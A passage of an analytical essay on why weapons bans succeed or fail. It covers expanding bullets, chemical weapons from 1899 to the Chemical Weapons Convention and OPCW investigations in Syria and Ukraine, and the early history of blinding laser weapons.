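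American policy has gone further. In 2015 the Defense Department opened a competition for a new service pistol that could fire expanding bullets. The army chose a SIG Sauer model in January 2017 and bought a hollow-point round, the M1153, alongside ordinary jacketed ammunition. Joshua Berry, a US Army lawyer, had argued in 2010 for re-examining the 1899 rule, citing soldiers who must stop a suicide bomber before he detonates his explosives. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer whose remarks Boothby reports, wondered whether greater safety for bystanders might justify a worse wound to the target. The 2017 article rejects this trade-off because the law of war does not rank the protection of civilians above the ban on needless suffering.

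Berry's case is strongest where a bystander is close and a second's delay could be fatal. Little of the shooting in war meets those conditions, and an army that issued the bullets for general use would also fire them at soldiers in open country. So far the American purchase is for a sidearm, which soldiers seldom fire in battle. Boothby expects the pressure to grow, since tight budgets encourage states to share weapons between police and armed forces. Boothby also warns that the customary rule might not survive if a significant number of states stocked expanding bullets for wars with other states.

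### Did armies need the bullet?

The *Small Arms Defense Journal* attributes armies' compliance to practical reasons. Jacketed bullets feed more reliably, particularly in machine guns. Armies also had no stated requirement for other bullets and wanted few types of ammunition in their supply lines. An army that badly wanted expanding bullets could have put up with the feeding and supply problems. On this account, the declaration is a clear example of the counterfactual problem, since it banned bullets that most armies would not have used anyway.

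Britain is the main counterexample, because it gave up the bullet after designing it, using it in battle and defending it at The Hague. Legal and public pressure must have had some effect, though a lawful alternative soon made the loss smaller. Around the turn of the century, armies began adopting pointed bullets, whose weight lies towards the rear. These tend to turn over inside the body and, according to 1914-1918-online, arguably do more damage than dum-dums. Britain adopted one in 1911, four years after joining the declaration.

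The older ban on explosive bullets also suggests that military need mattered. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 prohibited explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. When aircraft and light armoured vehicles later gave armies a strong reason to use small explosive rounds, armies adopted them with little protest from other governments. According to Trobec, lawyers now generally read the ban as covering only bullets for use against people, and some read it even more narrowly. Both declarations dealt with cheap ammunition and neither had inspectors, so price and verification cannot explain why one shrank so much more than the other. Military demand is a better explanation, although two cases are too few to be sure.

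### A ban written around construction

The declaration describes how a bullet is built because delegates wanted a rule that was easy to apply. As a result, it does not cover bullets with a complete jacket that wound just as badly. The *Small Arms Defense Journal* cites tests by the American army surgeon Martin Fackler on two versions of the same NATO rifle cartridge. The American bullet stayed intact in soft tissue, while the German one turned quickly and broke into fragments. Germany is a party to the declaration, and its 1992 military manual condemned bullets that deform or tumble early in the body. The manual's author later admitted not having known how German ammunition behaved.

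The wording can also raise doubts about bullets that don't work like dum-dums. Some sniper bullets have a small opening at the tip for accuracy, and the magazine complains that lawyers who judged them by appearance delayed their adoption. In 2010 American special forces and the Marine Corps adopted a new rifle round, the MK318, meant to perform consistently and to penetrate car windows and doors. The magazine argues that the round's favourable legal reviews help clarify what the declaration permits, but this is an American military lawyer's interpretation.

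At the 1995 review conference that adopted the ban on blinding lasers, Switzerland proposed a rule based on a bullet's effects. It would have prohibited bullets that, when fired from 25 metres or more, transferred over 20 joules per centimetre to the body in the first 15 centimetres. That is 300 joules, about three-fifths of what a 9 mm police bullet carries at the muzzle, so the limit might have covered some expanding pistol rounds as well as jacketed rifle bullets that fragment. States did not adopt the rule.

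Coupland and Loye agree that the declaration's strict wording does not always serve its purpose. A rule based on a bullet's effects comes closer to that purpose, but it is harder to apply than one an officer can check by looking at a cartridge. Germany replaced its fragmenting bullet in the early 1990s, and German tests found that the new one stayed whole at 25 and 50 metres. In a 2012 American test, it broke apart when fired into gelatine from 10 metres.

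## Chemical weapons before inspections

Like the bullets declaration, the 1899 declaration on gas described a device rather than a harm. States promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). No army had such a shell in 1899. In *Norms and Deterrence*, an essay on why states rarely use nuclear and chemical weapons, Price and Tannenwald argue that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter.

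The declaration's wording left two gaps. A shell that scattered metal balls as well as an irritant had more than one purpose, and Germany fired shells of that kind in October 1914. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened more than 5,000 steel cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. This attack arguably complied with the declaration because a cylinder is not a projectile, but it was harder to reconcile with the 1907 Hague rules on land warfare, which forbade poison however an army delivered it. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than shattering men with artillery.

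The loophole helps explain how Germany justified using gas first, but not the escalation that followed. Britain replied with its own chlorine cylinders in September 1915, and by 1916 both sides were firing lethal gas shells, which the declaration plainly prohibited. The American entry into the war in April 1917 caused the declaration to lapse, along with the one on bullets. Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs, that July. By common estimates, gas injured about 1.3 million people in the war and killed some 90,000. A better-drafted text would probably not have prevented this, since both sides violated even the clear ban on gas shells.

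### The Geneva Protocol

*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) traces the next ban to a US proposal, made at a conference on the arms trade, to prohibit exports of poison gas. States without a chemical industry objected that they would have no gas while the producers kept theirs. The delegates also had no good way to separate war gases from industrial chemicals, since several substances were both. Only a ban on production could have removed the inequality, but the conference had no mandate to negotiate one, so it banned the use of gas instead. It took the wording from a 1922 treaty that never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines.

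Poland persuaded the conference to add bacteriological weapons to the ban. Its delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, argued that they should be included because they were easier and cheaper to make than gas and a state could produce them in complete secrecy.

The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which made the protocol a contract. It therefore worked as a promise not to use gas first, and a party owed nothing to states that had not joined. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared this in reservations, which are formal statements that limit what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. Many other governments made similar ones. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), France's 1926 reservation also released it from its duties towards any enemy whose allies broke the protocol, so one country's breach could release an opponent from its duties towards a whole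 coalition.

The United States signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but did not become a party until April 1975, when it reserved the right to retaliate with chemical but not biological weapons. Japan had not ratified the protocol either, so it bound neither country during the Second World War.

### Who used gas, and against whom

Gas had already appeared in smaller wars by then. A table that Airminded, a blog on the history of air power, takes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) includes alleged British use at Archangel in 1919 and alleged French use in Morocco in 1925. The protocol entered into force in 1928. The largest uses between then and 1988 were these:

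| Dates | User and target | Approximate scale | Could the target reply in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–36 | Italy against Ethiopia | 4,900 bombs; perhaps 15,000 casualties | No |
| 1937–45 | Japan against China | 2,000 attacks and 80,000 casualties, by Chinese estimates | No |
| 1963–67 | Egypt against royalists in Yemen | Perhaps 1,400 deaths | No |
| 1983–88 | Iraq against Iran | More than 20,000 casualties, by US estimates | Not when the attacks began |
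| March 1988 | Iraq against the Kurdish town of Halabja | 3,200–5,000 deaths | No |

Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, though Ethiopia had joined only 13 days before Italy invaded. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, report that Italian aircraft dropped mustard bombs from December 1935 and later sprayed the agent from spray tanks. Mustard was especially effective because most Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothing and went barefoot or in sandals. The casualty figure in the table is a Soviet estimate, and reliable numbers probably don't exist.

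Italy claimed it used gas in response to Ethiopian war crimes, including the use of dum-dum bullets. The protocol has no exception for this, and Italy had made no reservation. According to *Force versus law* (1998), a study of the Red Cross in this war, Mussolini first justified gas, in October 1935, as a last resort to overcome resistance, and did not cite the enemy's methods until 28 December. The League of Nations did nothing effective to stop the attacks. Britain and France, its strongest members, wanted Italy as an ally against Germany.

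Egypt, also a party to the Geneva Protocol, reportedly used gas when it bombed royalist villages during Yemen's civil war. An attack on Kitaf in January 1967 reportedly killed more than 200 people. Egypt denied using gas. The Red Cross, which had not publicly condemned Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia, publicly condemned the attacks in Yemen twice in 1967, but the United Nations took no action.

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and added tabun, a nerve agent, in 1984. Iran started its own chemical programme during the war, but there is no solid evidence that it used chemical weapons against Iraq. Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja on 16 March 1988, just after Iranian and Kurdish forces took the town. Iraq also gassed Kurdish villages far from the front. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* notes that the protocol implicitly excludes civil wars, so those attacks may not have breached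 its terms.

### Europe in the Second World War

The main European powers all expected gas and prepared for it, and Britain and Germany exchanged pledges not to use it first. None of them used it as a deliberate method of battle against another. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) shows that they had several pretexts for doing so. Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło in September 1939, killing and injuring German soldiers. The German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish leadership had not ordered it, and a senior general stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941, German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve German soldiers had mustard wounds, but the commanders judged the evidence too weak to act on.

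In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers and sailors, and the gas caused many of the deaths. The Allies censored the medical reports. When the secret began to come out, they prepared a statement saying they would use gas only if the enemy did so first.

### Retaliation and usefulness

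Fear of retaliation in kind fits this record well. Each user in the table attacked an enemy that could not respond with gas when the attacks began. Japan is the most telling case because its army used gas widely in China but, apart from isolated incidents, not against American and British forces. President Roosevelt publicly threatened in June 1942 to retaliate. Iraq, after years of gassing Iranians, did not use gas in 1991 against an American-led coalition that could have done it far greater harm. Scharre and Lamberth conclude more generally that in the heat of war, armies fear enemy reprisals and not international disapproval.

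*Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) adds that Germany held back partly because many of its newest agents were not ready for delivery when war began, raw materials ran short, and conventional attacks were succeeding without gas. Germany later made some 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies did not have. But German experts wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too, and that fear may also have held Germany back.

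Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why states held back from using gas. Price and Tannenwald point out that Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each could retaliate. They also list wars in which one side could have used gas without fear of a reply, including those in Spain, Korea, Indochina, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan. SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971) covers allegations from the first five, though, and the United States used tear gas on a large scale in Vietnam. But none of these wars is known to have involved lethal gas on the scale seen in Ethiopia or Iran.

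Price and Tannenwald's best example is the American campaign in the Pacific. Gas would have been highly effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, and they see no threat of retaliation there. Japan could still have responded by gassing more Chinese people, so the threat was perhaps small rather than zero. American troops burned men alive in those caves with flamethrowers but kept their gas in storage.

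The prospect of retaliation did not deter Germany in 1915. It used gas against countries with chemical industries of their own, and they retaliated in kind within five months. The threat of retaliation may restrain an army less if it expects a quick breakthrough, or if its enemy will need months to prepare.

Another explanation is that gas works poorly against well-protected troops. GN-STAT (2025), a network of campaigners against the arms trade, adds that wind can blow gas back onto the user's own soldiers. This explanation accounts for the choice of victims about as well as fear of retaliation does, since barefoot soldiers and villagers had no masks and no gas to retaliate with. It also helps explain Germany's restraint early in the war, when its armies relied on speed.

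European planners thought gas had military uses. A British review in 1939 predicted that chemical troops would be used more than in the previous war. Masks for soldiers would not have protected every civilian in a large city, and neither side hesitated for long to bomb cities with explosives. Gas had little military value against a prepared army, which can explain why it was unattractive at the front, but not why no government dropped it on towns.

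### The taboo and military culture

The political scientist Richard Price holds that the ban changed what governments were willing to do. With Tannenwald, he argues that a long tradition of condemnation, which began almost by accident with the 1899 declaration, set gas apart from equally harmful weapons. The stigma kept armies from treating gas as ordinary equipment, so they entered the Second World War poorly prepared to use it. On this view, even deterrence depended partly on the taboo, because it made both sides see the use of gas as crossing a line.

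The strongest evidence for this is what countries said about using gas. During the American debate on ratifying the protocol, Senator David Reed defended gas as kinder than bayonets and shrapnel, much as Germany had in 1915. Neither Italy nor Iraq later claimed that gas was humane. Italy did not officially admit using it until 1996. Iraq admitted using it only in the last year of the war, and even then said that it supported the general rule. In the BackStory interview *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price argues that such denials reinforced the idea that gas was aberrant.

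The taboo did not stop Italy, Egypt or Iraq from using chemical weapons, though all three had joined the protocol. Price and Tannenwald reply that it applied most strongly between countries that regarded each other as civilised. Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve that rank, and Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans in 1988 that they lived on "a civilized continent". This is plausible, but the people whom governments dismissed as uncivilised also could not retaliate, so the cases in the table cannot separate the effect of the taboo from fear of retaliation.

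Moral revulsion also does not explain why Britain and Germany held back from using gas against each other in the Second World War. In June 1940 the head of the British army proposed using mustard gas on German troops if they landed, and Churchill supported preparations to do so. The British government would have used gas first to survive, and the German regime was murdering people in gas chambers while it refrained from using gas against British forces.

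Legro instead points to the armed forces' settled beliefs about how to win wars. British army officers disliked the scientists and complications that came with gas, while the air force preferred explosives and incendiaries. German commanders valued fast manoeuvre, which gas hindered by clogging supply lines and slowing the troops. So both countries played down incidents that might have led to a gas war, even as Britain answered a stray German raid on London in August 1940 by bombing Berlin.

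To test this, Legro compared seven episodes involving submarines, bombing and gas. His cultural theory correctly predicted whether escalation would follow in all seven. Three rival explanations each got three or fewer right: the confusion of war, the fear of a surprise attack, and the idea that all military organisations favour escalation. He did not include deterrence by threatened retaliation or Price's taboo among the rivals, so the result is little evidence for or against either. There is also a risk of inferring a military's culture from what it later did.

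In 1942 the British army ignored strong evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China, because retaliating might have led Japan to use gas against India, which was vulnerable. By 1944 that danger had passed, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. Fear can explain the first decision, but the second looks more like the military avoiding a weapon it did not want.

Culture did not decide whether gas was used in the First World War. By Legro's own account, the German army was sceptical of gas in 1915 but tried it in the hope of ending the stalemate in the trenches. He does not examine Italy, Egypt or Iraq, so it is unclear whether their officers liked gas more than Britain's did or used it because their enemies were weaker.

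### The response to Iraq

Iran complained to the United Nations in November 1983. In March 1984, experts sent by the Secretary-General confirmed that mustard and tabun had been used, and the Security Council condemned chemical warfare without naming Iraq. It did not name Iraq until 1986 and never imposed sanctions for the attacks. The United States also condemned Iraq's use of gas in March 1984, and it restored diplomatic relations with Iraq that November. Like Britain and France in 1936, it had a strategic reason to go easy on the offender, because it feared an Iranian victory.

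Governments did more about supply. Iraq had bought equipment and ingredients from Western companies, and in 1985 exporting countries formed the Australia Group to coordinate their controls. In 1987 the United Nations set up a standing mechanism, based legally on the Geneva Protocol, for the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use, as Zanders explains. Its investigators could confirm an attack but had no right to inspect the factories that made the gas, and Iraq's production and stockpiling broke no treaty.

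In January 1989, ten months after Halabja, 149 states met in Paris. According to BNB Legal's *Geneva Protocol 1925*, they reaffirmed the protocol and called on other states to join it. They also urged negotiators in Geneva to finish a complete ban soon. Those negotiations were already under way, and better relations between Washington and Moscow did much to speed them up. In 1987, for example, the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections at short notice. But Iraq gave the negotiators a recent example of a state that had armed itself lawfully and then used the weapons with little penalty.

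In May 1991, after a war in which American troops carried protective suits against Iraqi gas, President George H. W. Bush promised that once a new convention was in force, the United States would give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and would destroy its entire stockpile. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993.

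## Chemical weapons under inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine, protection against gas or law enforcement, and holds a type and amount that fit that use. This closed the gap that Germany had exploited at Ypres, because a cylinder of chlorine is a chemical weapon if its owner intends to release it on soldiers. But intention is hard to inspect, since waterworks also need chlorine, so the negotiators attached most of the routine checks to lists of specific chemicals.

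### How the checks work

The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a member may keep at most one tonne of them in total for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes on a large scale, including phosgene, a lethal gas used as a weapon in the First World War and now used to make plastics.

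On joining, each member declares any chemical weapons and weapons factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. Each member also reports every year on plants that handle more than set amounts of the listed chemicals. Inspectors visit some of these plants, and some plants that make other organic chemicals, to check that the equipment and stocks match the paperwork. They made 241 such visits in 2019.

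Routine inspections mostly test what a government has chosen to declare. For hidden sites, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused government can shield unrelated secrets but cannot refuse entry. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 elected members vote against it within 12 hours. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A likely reason is that the accuser might expose its intelligence sources, and a team that found nothing would help to clear the accused. We therefore don't know whether the threat of such an inspection deters cheating.

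Evidence from an alleged attack goes through a separate process, which the OPCW (2024) documented in its first report from Ukraine. On 20 September 2024, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Illinka heard a drone and then an object landing in their trench. Two days later, investigators from Ukraine's security service filmed themselves collecting a spent grenade, the stained soil beside it and a control sample of soil from about 10 metres away. OPCW staff later checked the seals on all three samples, interviewed four people in private and compared the time and location data in the videos with the written records. These checks confirmed the chain of custody, a continuous record of who held the evidence.

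The OPCW's laboratory then divided the samples into matching sets, and the Director-General sent them to two outside laboratories that worked independently. These "designated" laboratories must keep passing tests in identifying unknown chemicals. Both found CS, a common tear gas, in the grenade and the stained soil. One also found a trace of it in the control sample.

### The declared stockpiles

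Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction on site. Both countries missed the final deadline of April 2012, but Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. This was the first time an international body had confirmed the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

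The total leaves out the shells that Japanese forces abandoned in China, which Japan is still recovering, and anything that a member hid.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention to avoid an American attack. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus and killed between several hundred and 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange a deal under which Syria would give up its arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes. An international mission shipped it out of the country during a civil war, finishing by June 2014, and contractors destroyed the last of it by January 2016.

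The attacks continued. Government helicopters were dropping chlorine by the spring of 2014. Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, so removing the declared stocks still left the government with a crude weapon. In April 2017 a government aircraft released sarin over Khan Shaykhun, killing around 90 people. This meant that Syria had either hidden some of its old programme or restarted it.

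At first, the OPCW's investigators could determine only whether an attack had involved chemical weapons. From 2015, a joint team with the United Nations could also identify those responsible. It held the Syrian government responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack and several chlorine attacks, and Islamic State for mustard gas attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017. In June 2018, the convention's members bypassed the Security Council by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators itself.

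The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team has published five reports on Syria, four blaming the Syrian air force and one blaming Islamic State. The fifth report concluded that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 and injured dozens of civilians, according to *Addressing the threat from chemical weapons use*, a March 2026 statement by Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW. In April 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never used before.

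OPCW staff doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration from the start, and Syria amended it repeatedly. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, 19 of the staff's 26 questions about the declaration were still open. The new government has let inspectors in, and the OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 further sites might be linked to the old programme. In November 2026, Syrian officials were still discussing how to find and destroy the remnants (Hadawe, 2026, *Syria discusses addressing ousted regime's chemical weapons legacy at OPCW event*).

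### The Novichok poisonings

Less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The agent belonged to the Novichok group, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret and Russia had never declared. Four months later Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing it. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the agent but did not say where it came from. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia denies any involvement.

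In 2018 the schedules did not list Novichok agents, although using one as a poison already broke the convention. In November 2019 the members added them to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists. In August 2020 another Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He died in prison in 2024, and five European governments have since concluded that his death was also a poisoning, with a different substance, epibatidine.

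An assassin needs a tiny fraction of what an army needs, and inspections of chemical plants are unlikely to detect such a small amount. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how well the system would catch a country rebuilding a military arsenal. But they show that a major power was willing to keep a banned agent while claiming to have disarmed.

### Why police may use tear gas and armies may not

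The convention defines a riot control agent as a chemical not listed in its schedules that quickly irritates or disables people, with effects that fade soon after exposure ends. Police may use these agents, but members promise not to use them "as a method of warfare". Most governments thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on "other gases" covered tear gas, but Britain, Australia, Portugal and the United States came to disagree.

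American officials defended tear gas in Vietnam by pointing out that police forces everywhere used it. In 2003 the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, complained that in some situations the law let his troops shoot people but not use a non-lethal gas. The objection is reasonable where soldiers face a mixed crowd of fighters and civilians. Since 1975 the United States has reserved the right to use riot control agents defensively to save lives, such as in rescue missions, and the convention does not define "method of warfare" precisely enough to settle whether this is legal.

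Gas used in battle often adds to gunfire instead of replacing it. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024), Fernando Arias explained that irritants can force soldiers out of their trenches to be shot, and that governments banned their use in war with this in mind. Tear gas is also far more dangerous in a closed shelter than in an open street.

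A second answer is that using irritants risks escalation. Soldiers in a cloud of unknown gas can't tell at once whether it is lethal, and their side may reply with something worse. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* adds that a programme to build large irritant munitions can hide work on deadlier ones. The First World War supports the fear of escalation, since irritants came first and chlorine followed within months. Vietnam is an imperfect counterexample, because the side under attack had no lethal gas to use in reply.

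In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and about 130 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. In 2021 the members of the convention decided that the police exception does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

### Ukraine's count of gas attacks

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the convention. Ukraine's defence ministry has been recording Russian attacks with chemical munitions since February 2023 and regularly publishes a running total. The June 2024 total comes from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine presents proof of Russian chemical warfare to international body* (2024), the June 2025 total from a statement by the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW (2025), and the latest total from Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The monthly averages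 are calculated from these totals.

| Date | Total so far | Average per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2024 | 3,201 | About 200 (since February 2023) |
| End of June 2025 | 9,905 | About 550 |
| Mid-November 2026 | About 14,000 | About 250 |

Monthly counts vary widely. Ukraine recorded 639 cases in the month to 24 June 2024, then 447 that August and 323 in October. 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reported 844 for one month in early 2025. Ukrinform's *Russian troops use chemical munitions nearly 400 times in February* (2026) gives 224 for January 2026 and nearly 400 for February. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Reports Over 13,300 Russian Chemical Attacks Since 2022* (2026) reports that the ministry called the level of use "consistently high" when the total since 2022 passed 13,300 in the first half of 2026. By the ministry's own totals, though, the monthly average since mid-2025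 is less than half that of the year before.

It is unclear how many of these cases involved tear gas grenades dropped by drone. Ukrainian officials describe this as a standard method but have published no figure for its share. By June 2024, they had identified two models of tear gas grenade in 31% of cases. In October 2024, they could identify the gas in only 15 of the 323 cases, according to the Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. A detector that can identify unfamiliar mixtures costs $100,000 to $600,000, and Ukraine had hundreds fewer than it needed. Specialists would also have to walk kilometres under fire to collect samples.

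By July 2025, Ukrainian prosecutors had verified 72 of more than 6,000 reports, or about 1%. The rest may be true, but the total remains one side's tally of mostly unexamined incidents. Most incidents did limited physical harm. Ukraine says troops needed medical care in about 3,000 of the 14,000 cases, and by mid-2025 prosecutors had confirmed three deaths. Many infantrymen told the *Kyiv Independent* in 2024 they worried more about bombs, artillery and explosive drones.

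### What the OPCW confirmed

Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the OPCW said neither side had adequately substantiated its accusations or formally asked for an investigation. Ukraine then requested technical help, which led to three reports. The first, in November 2024, concerned the grenade at Illinka.

For the second, in February 2025, the OPCW (2025) examined nine samples from three incidents in October 2024. The laboratories found CS in all four grenades and in the soil and plants beside them. Some of the supporting evidence was weaker. For example, the team could not confirm the date of one soldier's photograph of a grenade.

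The third report, in June 2025, offers the best clue to where the grenades came from. On 28 February 2025, a Ukrainian border guard near Mariivka was watching intercepted video from an approaching drone and recognised power lines that cross the Dnieper from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces hold. A colleague shot the drone down about 30 metres from their position. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), the laboratories found CS in two grenades from the site and traces of it on the drone's frame.

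None of these reports attributes the grenades to Russia. Arias told members in November 2024 that Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to determine the content and nature of the grenade, and that nobody had yet asked it to establish the full facts or help identify the perpetrators. The team that identifies perpetrators in Syria has no standing mandate for Ukraine, although the 2018 decision allows the OPCW to help any member investigate an attack on its own territory. In July 2025 Ukraine asked for an independent mechanism to identify those responsible.

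In November 2026 Ukraine instead published a national investigation of the Illinka attack, done with OPCW help. It was the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military, according to an Associated Press report summarised by Meduza. The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence up to its standards. That supports the integrity of the samples, but it is not an OPCW finding that Russia was responsible. Ukrainian prosecutors have also named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect, alleging that the officer ordered attacks in which troops dropped at least seven CS grenades.

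### Russia's answer and the council vote

Russia denies using banned munitions. In November 2024 its foreign ministry accused OPCW staff of taking part in a Ukrainian provocation (TASS, *OPCW technical secretariat involved in Kiev's chemical provocation against Russia*, 2024). In early 2025 Russia said it had found discrepancies in the second report and questioned the chain of custody (Rozei, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, 2025). Its envoy dismissed the 2026 investigation, saying it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

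The objection about custody has some basis, because one of the warring sides collected every sample before the OPCW received it. But the video records, seals and interviews make tampering harder, and a single faked post would not explain CS in seven grenades from five incidents.

Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons, including munitions filled with chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, in January and April 2026. Ukraine denies this and says that its forces hold no riot control agents for combat. The OPCW has not confirmed the Russian claims. Russia complains that the OPCW has delayed sending experts, and now expects a visit in 2027, according to *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026).

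Russia has faced modest diplomatic consequences. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth year in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, receiving 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to Pressorg24's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*. Russia's envoy complained that a politically united bloc now held more than a third of the council. The next day, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for an end to the use of gas in Ukraine and for the OPCW to help identify the perpetrators, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Western governments have also imposed sanctions on Russian units and officials. These measures have not ended the attacks that Ukraine records.

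### Whether irritants are wearing away the wider ban

The ban on using riot control agents in war has eroded badly if even a small part of Ukraine's count of violations is accurate. Dutch intelligence concluded in 2025 that Russia's use of chemical weapons was large-scale and systematic, and warned that it might become normal. Inspections offer little protection against this because police can lawfully keep the same grenades, so an inspector could visit the factory that made them and find nothing illegal.

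Tear gas was cheap long before 2022, so its low price makes these attacks easy but can't explain when they began or why they became less frequent after mid-2025. Ukraine attributes the earlier increase to Russia's failure to win quickly and to a new model of grenade that the Russian army received in late 2023. Soldiers in trenches and shelters are also hard to reach with explosives alone, which gives an attacker a reason to use gas.

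Agreement on what the ban covers has held up better than compliance with it. American officials in the 1960s argued openly that tear gas was lawful in war. Russia denies using it and accuses Ukraine of using it, so it still publicly treats the rule as binding. No member has left the convention over tear gas. Something other than fear of retaliation also seems to explain Ukraine's reported restraint. Ukraine could obtain tear gas cheaply and reply in kind, but it depends on governments that condemn the practice.

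The more serious danger is a move from irritants to lethal agents. The United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 chemical, and Dutch intelligence has since made the same accusation. The OPCW's laboratories have reported only CS and related compounds in the samples from Ukraine. If they confirmed chloropicrin, the case for treating tear gas as the first step towards worse weapons would be much stronger. Ukraine cannot identify the gas in most attacks, which makes such a change hard to detect and leaves soldiers with the uncertainty that the ban on irritants was meant to prevent.

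## Blinding lasers

The laser protocol covers only lasting blindness and allows dazzling, unlike the ban on tear gas in war, which covers an effect that soon wears off.

Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) explains that lasers endanger the eye because it concentrates a beam about 100,000-fold onto a small point of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. A strong pulse burns that point or bursts the blood vessels beneath it, and no treatment reverses the damage. The danger is greatest at wavelengths between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres. Some of these wavelengths are invisible, so a victim may have no reason to look away.

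### The weapons of the early 1990s

By 1995 the United States had spent, by some estimates, more than $400 million on lasers to attack eyes and sensors, but had not fully fielded any of them. Human Rights Watch listed five prototypes. Stingray and Outrider were mounted on vehicles, while Dazer, Cobra and the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) were portable. The United States sent Stingray and Dazer to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them.

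The LCMS, which fitted onto an M16 rifle, was closest to production. The US Army said it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet, or about 900 metres. It was expensive, at $85,000 to $100,000 each, and the army planned to buy around 2,500. The army described the LCMS as a device for finding and disabling enemy optics. Human Rights Watch objected that when the beam is aimed at binoculars, the lenses intensify it and it injures the person looking through them.

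China was more open about the purpose of its laser. In spring 1995 the state arms company Norinco exhibited the ZM-87, a 33-kilogram laser on a tripod, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco said in its sales leaflet that the laser would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. It gave a range of two to three kilometres for injuring the naked eye and ten kilometres for temporary flash blindness.

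### The Pentagon's reversal

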